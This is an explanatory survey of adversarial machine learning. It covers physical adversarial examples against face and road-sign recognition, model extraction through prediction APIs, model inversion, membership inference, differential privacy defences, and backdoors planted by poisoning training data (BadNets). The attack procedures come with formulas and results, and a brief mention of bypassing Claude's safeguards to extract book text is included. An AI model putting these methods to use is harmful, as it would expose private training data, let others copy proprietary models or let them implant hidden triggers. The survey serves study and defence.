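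| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

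Dodging nearly always worked, while the success of impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network until the team enlarged the frames to 10% of the picture. The researchers think this was because the network associated glasses with C, the only one of the three who wore them in the training photographs.

The team took all the pictures in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. These conditions are similar to those at a door inside an office building, but not to those of a street camera. The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service that returned only the three most likely names and their scores. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but the researchers added the frames to digital photographs instead of having people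 wear them in front of a camera. In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) reported more reliable and less conspicuous frames.

### The objection from moving cars

Both experiments held the camera nearly still. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. If an altered sign fools the network from only a few of those positions, the car will read it correctly in most frames and can use the majority reading.

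The group, at the University of Illinois, used three existing attacks to make adversarial stop signs. They designed some to fool YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, and others to fool a road sign classifier. They printed the signs on office paper, photographed them from two distances, and measured how often YOLO found a stop sign.

| Sign | Attack made for | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
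|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | YOLO | 57% | 29% |
| Small steps | YOLO | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | YOLO | 34% | 33% |
| Unaltered | – | 67% | 30% |
| Fast gradient sign | Sign classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Small steps | Sign classifier | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS | Sign classifier | 67% | 34% |

The attacks substantially impaired YOLO at half a metre but had no effect at a metre and a half. In a road test, the group fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely missed an altered sign. It mistook one for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others.

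The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. One attack made for the sign classifier worked much better from further away, cutting detection from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the attack's coarser pattern and concluded that each attack has a distance at which it works best. YOLO also detected only 28% to 30% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which made it hard to measure an attack's effect at that distance. They admitted that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it targeted parts of the output unrelated to stop signs. None of the three attacks had been designed to survive a change of viewpoint. The group recognised this and asked whether anyone could make an example that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

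### Optimising over many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the question within weeks. Ordinary attacks look for a change that works on one image. Theirs looks for a change that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions T, such as rotations, shifts, lighting and camera noise. If t is one condition drawn at random from that range, then t(x′) is what the camera would see of the altered object x′, and the attacker solves

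$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

P is the probability that the network assigns to the chosen wrong class y. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same conditions, and λ is the weight given to d. At each step, the attack draws a fresh sample of conditions, averages the gradients and adjusts the object's surface colours. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used the same kind of averaging against randomised defences.

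The logarithm steers the attack away from patterns that fail from some angles. Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from the front but 1% from the left and the right, while another gives it 60% from all three directions. The average logarithm is −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the attack selects the second.

Athalye's group first tested the method on 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures, each under 1,000 random conditions. The network gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. The rate was 83.4% for computer models of solid objects. The group then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs, as another wrong object in 16%, and correctly in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%.

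This disproved the idea that a change of viewpoint reliably prevents the network from being fooled. It answered Lu's main point, about distance, less completely, because the simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, while the Illinois group had tripled the distance. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change, and the method isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. Athalye and his co-authors also wrote that adversarial objects are a practical concern for real systems, but they had tested only one public classifier, Inception v3, whose parameters they knew.

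### Stickers on stop signs

That same summer, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested road signs over a much wider range of distances in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They also optimised over many views, but used real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes. They altered the signs only by adding a few black and white patches meant to pass for graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

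The researchers attacked two sign classifiers that they had built and knew completely. One was trained on American signs and was 91% accurate, and the other was trained mostly on German signs and was 95.7% accurate. In the stationary tests, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. With stickers on the sign, the American classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions, and the German one labeled it a speed limit of 80 from 12. A different set of stickers, which spelled out words, worked from only 10 positions, and all the failures were within 10 feet.

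For the road tests, the researchers filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame, since a real car would probably not process them all. With the stickers on, the American classifier labeled the sign as the intended speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, and the German one did so in 87.5%. Taking a majority vote across frames would not have corrected either classifier.

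However, the researchers had cropped every frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still failed to recognize a stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases. The researchers did not test a complete driving system.

### Classifiers and detectors

The next dispute was over the cropping. A classifier labels a picture that is already mostly one object, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a street scene, draw a box around it and label it. In October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's pictures and videos of stickered signs. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs.

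Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers' apparent success did not show that they worked despite changes in either. A detector's boxes are also inaccurate, so an adversarial pattern would have to work wherever it fell inside the box. A detector also processes the sign's surroundings, in more detail than the 32 × 32 pixels that Eykholt's classifiers received.

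Lu and colleagues were right that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object. But the stickers had been optimised against other networks, so their failure was weak evidence about an attack aimed at a detector, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune. Two months later, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled both detectors. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reports that some of their physical objects also worked, though the changes had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended Eykholt's method, with posters or stickers that made a detector miss a stop sign and other stickers that made it detect one where there was none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN, though a person would probably notice the changes.

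By mid-2018, physical attacks on detectors were clearly possible. But they had also become conspicuous, so it was unclear why an attacker would bother with them.

### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton questioned an assumption in most papers on defences, that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work within those limits, and found no compelling example.

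The attackers Gilmer and colleagues did find had much more freedom. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or refilm a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers design their images from scratch. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues thought that someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint would choose a good disguise over patterned glasses, because the disguise would fool the guard as well as the camera.

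Their main example was the stop sign. Anyone can knock one over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model of car, from every angle and in any light. Storms also blow signs down, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The argument is strong when the attacker just wants the sign gone, but weaker when the attacker wants to go unnoticed. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, who may well report it, while stickers that look like graffiti affect only the machine and might stay up for a long time. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. But they argue that attackers don't need this advantage, so a defence that stops only small changes leaves them plenty of other options.

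They demonstrated this on Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background of each digit, but without limit, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

Defences can help an unsophisticated attacker who submits ordinary images until the system gets one wrong. Mądry's training more than doubled the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and so more than doubled the chance that each image such an attacker submitted would succeed.

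### Small changes as a test of reliability

The same paper also makes the case for studying small changes, partly because one of its authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped start the practice. He and his colleagues had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the right answer stays the same, so researchers can test a network on millions of new images without asking anyone to label them. They have no such automatic check for a sign covered in graffiti.

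Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He thought security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He recommended weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

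Research on stop signs gives this side some support. ShapeShifter also reports that an ordinary detector misread real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or foreign words on them, none of which would confuse a person. A network that fails on a slightly altered sign may therefore make errors that matter even without an attacker. But by 2018 solutions had not carried over as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the best defences were trained directly on the toy problem and did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

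### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers later attacked systems that people could buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. The paper calls this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. Both were demonstrations, whereas the pirates and spammers in Gilmer's examples were real attackers using cruder methods.

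A single success doesn't show how vulnerable cars are in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), published at a security conference in 2025, presents the first large-scale measurement of attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but most did not carry over, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the system in every frame. In 2017 Lu's group had expected a majority vote over frames to give cars similar protection.

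Many new attacks still skip this step. *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) tested its altered signs, printed on A4 paper, against academic classifiers. The attack's success rate fell as the camera moved away, though the printouts were also much smaller than real signs.

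## Copying models and exposing training data through prediction services

The attacks on images, malware detectors and road signs were designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Around 2015, researchers began to ask what an attacker could learn from a model's correct answers.

By then, companies were selling machine learning over the internet. A customer uploaded a table of data to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm such as BigML, and the service trained a model that the customer could use to get predictions for new cases. Google and BigML also let customers charge others to use their models, and Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. Amazon and Google did not let anyone download a model, so an owner could reasonably assume that the model and the medical records or purchases used to train it were secret.

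Most services returned both a label and confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigned to the classes. BigML reported these scores to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used these scores for model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its total into a probability. With weights w and a bias β, it computes

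$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot x+\beta=\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}$$

The second formula turns each answer into a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with two features has three unknowns, so three queries are enough:

| Input | Answer | ln(f/(1−f)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | β = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w₁ + β = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w₂ + β = 0 |

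The bias is 1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer for any other input without paying for it, such as 0.881 for the input (1, 1).

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data the owner used to train it. In tests on public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. At Google's minimum price, copying a model this way would cost less than ten cents.

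Neural networks have no such direct solution, but the attacker can train a copy to reproduce the returned probabilities. For one small network with 2,225 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the original on 97.2% of random inputs after 2,225 queries, and on 99.99% after 11,125.

Decision trees need a different method. All inputs that end at the same leaf of a tree get the same score, so the score identifies the leaf. If a tree splits on size at 40 and 60, the attacker can find both points by varying the size, keeping everything else fixed, and narrowing down where the score changes. Doing this for every feature eventually maps the whole tree. BigML also answered queries with some features left blank, which let the attacker explore a tree from the top down. On a tree trained on tax records, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

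The table shows four of the attacks on the two online services. In each case the copy's predictions matched the original's on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
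| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The census model took more queries because Amazon sorted numbers into ranges before using them, and the attackers first had to find where each range began. They attacked only models in their own accounts.

### BigML's reply, and hiding the scores

BigML replied on its blog in September 2016, after *Wired* covered the research. The post, *Hype or Reality?* by atakancetinsoy, argued that the attacks threatened none of the company's users, because owners could already download their own models and nobody was charging others for predictions. It also called many of the results obvious, since anyone who can query a model can use it to label data and train an imitation, just as someone who looks up enough fares can reproduce an airline's pricing. It added that if a model were worth protecting, its owner could raise the price per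 prediction, BigML could detect and slow down systematic querying, and the law would discourage theft.

BigML was right that its customers had little to lose at the time. But its post conceded that the research might matter for Amazon and Microsoft, which charged owners for predictions from their own models. It is also less obvious that an attacker can make an exact copy for a few cents than a rough one. BigML's claim that more complex models would be harder to copy fits what Tramèr's group suspected about models that combine many trees, but the group had not tested any.

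The simplest defence is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks against this defence. Their best general attack trained a rough copy, found the inputs the copy was least certain about, asked the service to label them, and retrained the copy. The table gives the average number of queries per model.

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
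|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 98–99% |

Hiding the scores made extraction 20 to 100 times as expensive. Even so, 26,000 queries would cost $13 at Google's minimum price, which is little to someone trying to get past a fraud detector. Rounding the scores helped less. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic models, and with two or three places the attack still worked far better than with labels alone.

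### Substitutes good enough for an attack

An attacker who wants to fool a model does not need an accurate copy. Researchers had already evaded malware detectors by attacking surrogate models, and adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. But the attacker usually needed a substantial collection of data to train the surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Papernot, Goodfellow and others, describes how to start with about a hundred images and use only the service's labels:

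1. Ask the service to label the images.
2. Train a substitute model on the images and labels.
3. Alter each image slightly in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for the label.
4. Add the altered images to the collection and repeat.

If S is the current collection, O(x) the service's label for x, and J the gradient of the substitute's output for that label, the next collection is

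$$S_{\text{next}}=S\cup\{\,x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J_{O(x)}(x)) : x\in S\,\}$$

The step size λ was usually 0.1. The new images show the attacker where the service's labels change, which random noise had not done. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

The researchers first attacked a network that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained for them on MNIST. They wrote 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and used them to build a substitute model. The substitute classified only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but the MetaMind network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it, compared with about 5% of unaltered digits. When the researchers started from 150 MNIST test images instead, the network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. They made these examples with the fast gradient sign method, changing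 pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the substitute. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94%. A more efficient way of choosing queries raised the Google model's rate to 97.72% after 2,000 queries.

The substitute also exposed weak defences. The researchers trained an MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples with changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Direct attacks succeeded 10% of the time, while attacks built using a substitute succeeded 39% of the time. That gap is a sign of gradient masking. Training with changes of 0.3 reduced both rates to about 1%.

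These targets were again models in the researchers' own accounts, all trained on small images of digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's Prediction API, used in these tests, was a tool for training models on customers' own data. Google had trained a different service, Cloud Vision, on a large collection of its own images. The experiment showed that an attacker who knew almost nothing about a remote model could mislead it, but did not test how many queries a large commercial image classifier would require.

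Papernot's group doubted that services could spot the attack, because several users could split the queries among themselves. Splitting the queries would also make it harder to carry out BigML's proposal to slow down suspicious customers.

### Reconstructing faces

Confidence scores can also reveal something about the people in the training data. In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from a model's output to its input. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied it to face recognition. Their attacker knows a person's name and wants to know what the person looks like. Starting from a blank image, the attacker follows the gradient to reduce

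$$c(x)=1-f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

where f_name(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows that person. The result is an image that the model confidently assigns to the name.

"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" (2015) trained three kinds of facial recognition model on seven photographs each of 40 people, then tested whether paid online workers could recognise faces reconstructed from the models. Workers had to pick the matching person from five photographs or say that none matched. For the simplest model, a softmax classifier, about 75% of answers were correct, compared with less than 20% for random guessing. Skilled workers scored close to 95%, but they were selected for getting at least 75% right over five or more tasks, so their score was bound to be high. Reconstructions from the other two models, which had hidden layers, were blurrier,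 and workers identified them less accurately.

Most of these attacks used the model's parameters. An attacker with only the confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. For the softmax classifier, the images reconstructed this way looked just as good. For the other two models, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing a single face would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the softmax reconstructions unrecognisable.

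Tramèr's group found that reconstructing faces from a classifier's training data took far fewer queries if they copied the model first. Reconstructing them directly from the scores of a softmax classifier took about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people. The group used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the classifier, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer.

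Model inversion finds an image typical of a class and does not recover particular training images. In the face reconstructions, each class was one person photographed in similar conditions, so a typical image looked like that person and is easy to mistake for a recovered photograph. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) ran model inversion on a CIFAR-10 network, whose classes contain thousands of different aeroplanes or dogs. People could not recognise the resulting images, which at best vaguely resembled an average of the class. Inversion can therefore expose someone when a class stands for a single person.

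The success with faces also depended on simple models. Jia later wrote in *The Secret Revealer* that earlier attempts to invert neural networks had not produced convincing results, and reported a new method with high success rates on deep networks.

Fredrikson's group also used inversion to guess missing survey answers, such as whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. They attacked decision trees in BigML's public gallery. An attacker who knew a person's other answers and how many training records had followed each path through the tree could guess the missing answer with no false positives if the person was in the training data. The guesses were much less precise for people outside the training data.

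That difference matters because a model that correctly links a visible trait to a disease reveals something about everyone with that trait, including people whose data the model's owner never had. Shokri and colleagues argued that no useful model can avoid this, and proposed measuring only the additional risk to people in the training data.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. The answer can expose private information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals the diagnosis.

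The attack works because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. The attacker cannot tell how large this difference is from the target model alone, so Shokri and colleagues trained imitations, called shadow models, whose training data they knew:

1. Gather records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on some of these records, using the same online service as the target if possible.
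3. Query each shadow model with records it was trained on and records it was not, and label its answers "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. Send the record in question to the target model and give its answer to this classifier.

The researchers tested the attack on models trained by Google's service, using equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data. Precision is the share of records the attack labeled "in" that were actually in the training data, so random guessing would score 50%.

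| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Census records | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |

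The attack worked better on purchase models that overfit more, meaning their accuracy on new data fell further below their accuracy on the training data. Models with more classes also give the attacker more probabilities to use in each answer. The attack did no better than guessing on the census model, which had almost no accuracy gap and only two classes.

Overfitting only partly explained the leakage. On the purchase data with 100 classes, Amazon's default model had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than Google's (47 percentage points against 34), but it leaked less. The attack's median precision across classes was 74% for Amazon and 94% for Google. These two figures, which Shokri and colleagues call the attack's "accuracy", are the paper's best-known results.

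As with detectors of adversarial images, most positive results would be false alarms in practice, because few of the records an attacker might check would be in the training data. If only one record in 100 were, about seven out of eight positive results would be wrong, even for the purchase model with 100 classes.

The attacker also needs suitable data for the shadow models. Shokri's group showed that an attacker with no data could create some by altering random records until the target model classified them with enough confidence. The resulting attack had a precision of about 90% but found only 53% of the members. Each of the 30,000 artificial records took an average of 156 queries to make, or nearly five million queries in all, which would cost more than $2,000 at Google's minimum price. *ML-Leaks* (2018), a follow-up, reports that one shadow model worked about as well as ten, and that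 the three highest probabilities in each answer were enough. Against a Google model trained on the purchase data, this simpler attack had a precision of 90% and found 89% of the members.

Returning only a label cut the share of records that the attack classified correctly from 92% to 66% on a neural network trained on purchases. The attack still worked because the network made different mistakes on new records than on those it had learned from. A penalty on large weights was more useful. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger one cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to chance, but lowered the model's to 63%.

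### Differential privacy

These defences had been tested against only one attack. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against all of them, by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training method that makes some random choices, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

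$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

When ε is small, an observer can learn very little about whether the data included the record. With ε at 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. That limit rises to 7.4 times when ε is 2 and nearly 3,000 times when ε is 8.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, built this guarantee into the training of neural networks. Ordinary training averages the gradients for a group of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. An unusual record may have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace. Abadi and colleagues changed each step of training as follows:

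1. Pick a random group of examples and compute the gradient for each one separately.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a limit C by shrinking it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the size of the group and adjust the parameters.

For an example with gradient g, clipping gives

$$\bar g=\frac{g}{\max(1,\lVert g\rVert_2/C)}$$

If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Each example can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, so a suitable amount of noise can hide whether that example was in the training data.

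Each step weakens the privacy guarantee a little, and training takes thousands of steps. Abadi's group also found a tighter way to calculate the total privacy loss. In one example with 10,000 steps, the best earlier method guaranteed only an ε of 9.34, while theirs guaranteed 1.26 for the same training.

At an ε of 8, their networks reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10. The networks that Mądry's group trained in the ordinary way reached 99.2% and 95.2%, but their CIFAR-10 network was much larger, so privacy accounts for only part of the difference. An ε of 8 is also a weak guarantee. It permits an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data to become more than 99.9% sure, though real attacks may fall far short of that.

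Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that does not use its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but anyone can copy the resulting model.

### Learning from a vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a different method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). The owner divides the sensitive data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public images, and the owner trains a "student" on the results. Only the student is released. If n_j teachers vote for class j, the student receives the label

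$$\arg\max_j\Big\{n_j+\mathrm{Lap}\Big(\frac1\gamma\Big)\Big\}$$

Lap(1/γ) is random noise with a typical size of 1/γ votes. In the main tests γ was 0.05, so the noise was about 20 votes. Suppose 200 teachers label an image as a 7 and 50 label it as a 1. Each person's record is in only one teacher's data, so removing it can change at most one vote, and the noise hides that change. The noise is very unlikely to overturn a lead of 150, so the label is still useful.

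*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains why the owner can't safely release the teachers. The vote hides individual records, but each teacher was trained directly on sensitive data, and its parameters might reveal some of it. The student is trained with only a fixed number of noisy labels, so the data's privacy does not weaken however many questions the student later answers.

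The privacy loss, ε, grows with the number of labels the teachers provide, so Papernot and colleagues had the student learn mostly from unlabelled images. A standard calculation gave an ε of 5.80 for the 100 labels used on MNIST and about 26 for the 1,000 used on photographs of house numbers. They reduced these figures to 2.04 and 8.19 by accounting for how little a vote reveals when nearly all the teachers agree.

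| Method | Images | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | MNIST | 8 | 97% |
| PATE | MNIST | 2.04 | 98.00% |
| Clipping and noise | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% |
| PATE | House numbers | 8.19 | 90.66% |

An earlier private method had reached about 92% accuracy on the house-number images, but its total ε was over 600,000, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. PATE lost little accuracy on these simple images, but it needed public images similar to the private ones. Similar public data may be hard to find for cases such as rare medical scans.

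Researchers were still improving both methods in 2025. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that the added noise makes results vary more between training runs. It proposes statistical tests to check whether a new method is really better than an old one.

### Commercial language models in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell access to language models in much the same way, and both kinds of leak have returned on a larger scale. In 2024, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr used the scores returned with answers to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The last layer is a small part of a model, and the greater commercial concern is now distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this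 with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Dividing the queries among many users, as Papernot's group had suggested, makes them harder to detect.

Language models can also reproduce training text word for word, which exposes far more than membership inference does. In January 2026, researchers led by Ahmed Ahmed and A. Feder Cooper reported that they had extracted long passages of copyrighted books from several commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced almost an entire book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue. The amount an attacker could extract depended on the model, the book and the safeguards.

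## Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training data can change what the model learns. Researchers had studied this kind of attack, called poisoning, on spam filters since the 2000s, and the attacker usually wanted the filter to make more mistakes. In 2017, researchers showed that an attacker could instead train a deep network to work normally unless its input contained a mark the attacker had chosen, called a trigger.

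### One bad example in a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to do the most damage with a single added training example. The attacker gives the example a wrong label and looks for the image x_c that most increases the trained model's loss on a separate set of m images:

$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

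Here x_k is one of those images, y_k is its label (+1 or −1), and f_{x_c} is the model trained with the extra example x_c. Every change to x_c also changes the model, so the attacker needs to know how the trained model responds to a small change in one training example. For a support vector machine, this response can be calculated with a formula. The attacker copies an image of one digit, labels it as another, and changes the image in small steps along the gradient, retraining the model after each step.

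When a model learned to tell two digits apart from 100 training images, one such example raised its error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These figures come from a few illustrative runs, and the results varied widely. The attacker also knew all the training data. Biggio and colleagues called this generally unrealistic but suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead.

Attacks of this kind are easy to notice, because anyone who tests the model will see that it has become less accurate.

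### How far Tay was a case of poisoning

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, looks like a case of poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft designed it to learn from the people it talked to. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

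The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words. This is not poisoning, because it does not require changing the model. Tay wrote other offensive tweets itself and may have learned them from users, but Microsoft did not disclose the vulnerability. The public evidence therefore shows that users could control what Tay posted, but not that they had poisoned its training.

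### BadNets

Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a finished network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest supplier could do. In their first scenario, a user sends the supplier training data and a network design, and the supplier returns the trained parameters. The user accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on test images that the supplier has never seen. The supplier therefore wants parameters Θ that satisfy two conditions:

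$$\mathrm{accuracy}(F_\Theta,\,D_{\text{test}})\ge a^{*}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_\Theta(x)=\text{the attacker's label if } x \text{ contains the trigger}$$

D_test is the user's test set and a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. Because the user has fixed the network's design, the supplier cannot attach a second network to detect the trigger, so the same network has to learn both tasks. Gu and colleagues trained it to do both by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them wrong labels, and training on the originals and copies together.

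BadNets first tested the backdoor on MNIST digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in ordinary digits. A separate network was trained for each of the 90 combinations of a digit and a wrong label. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network read every digit as the next one. That network's error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

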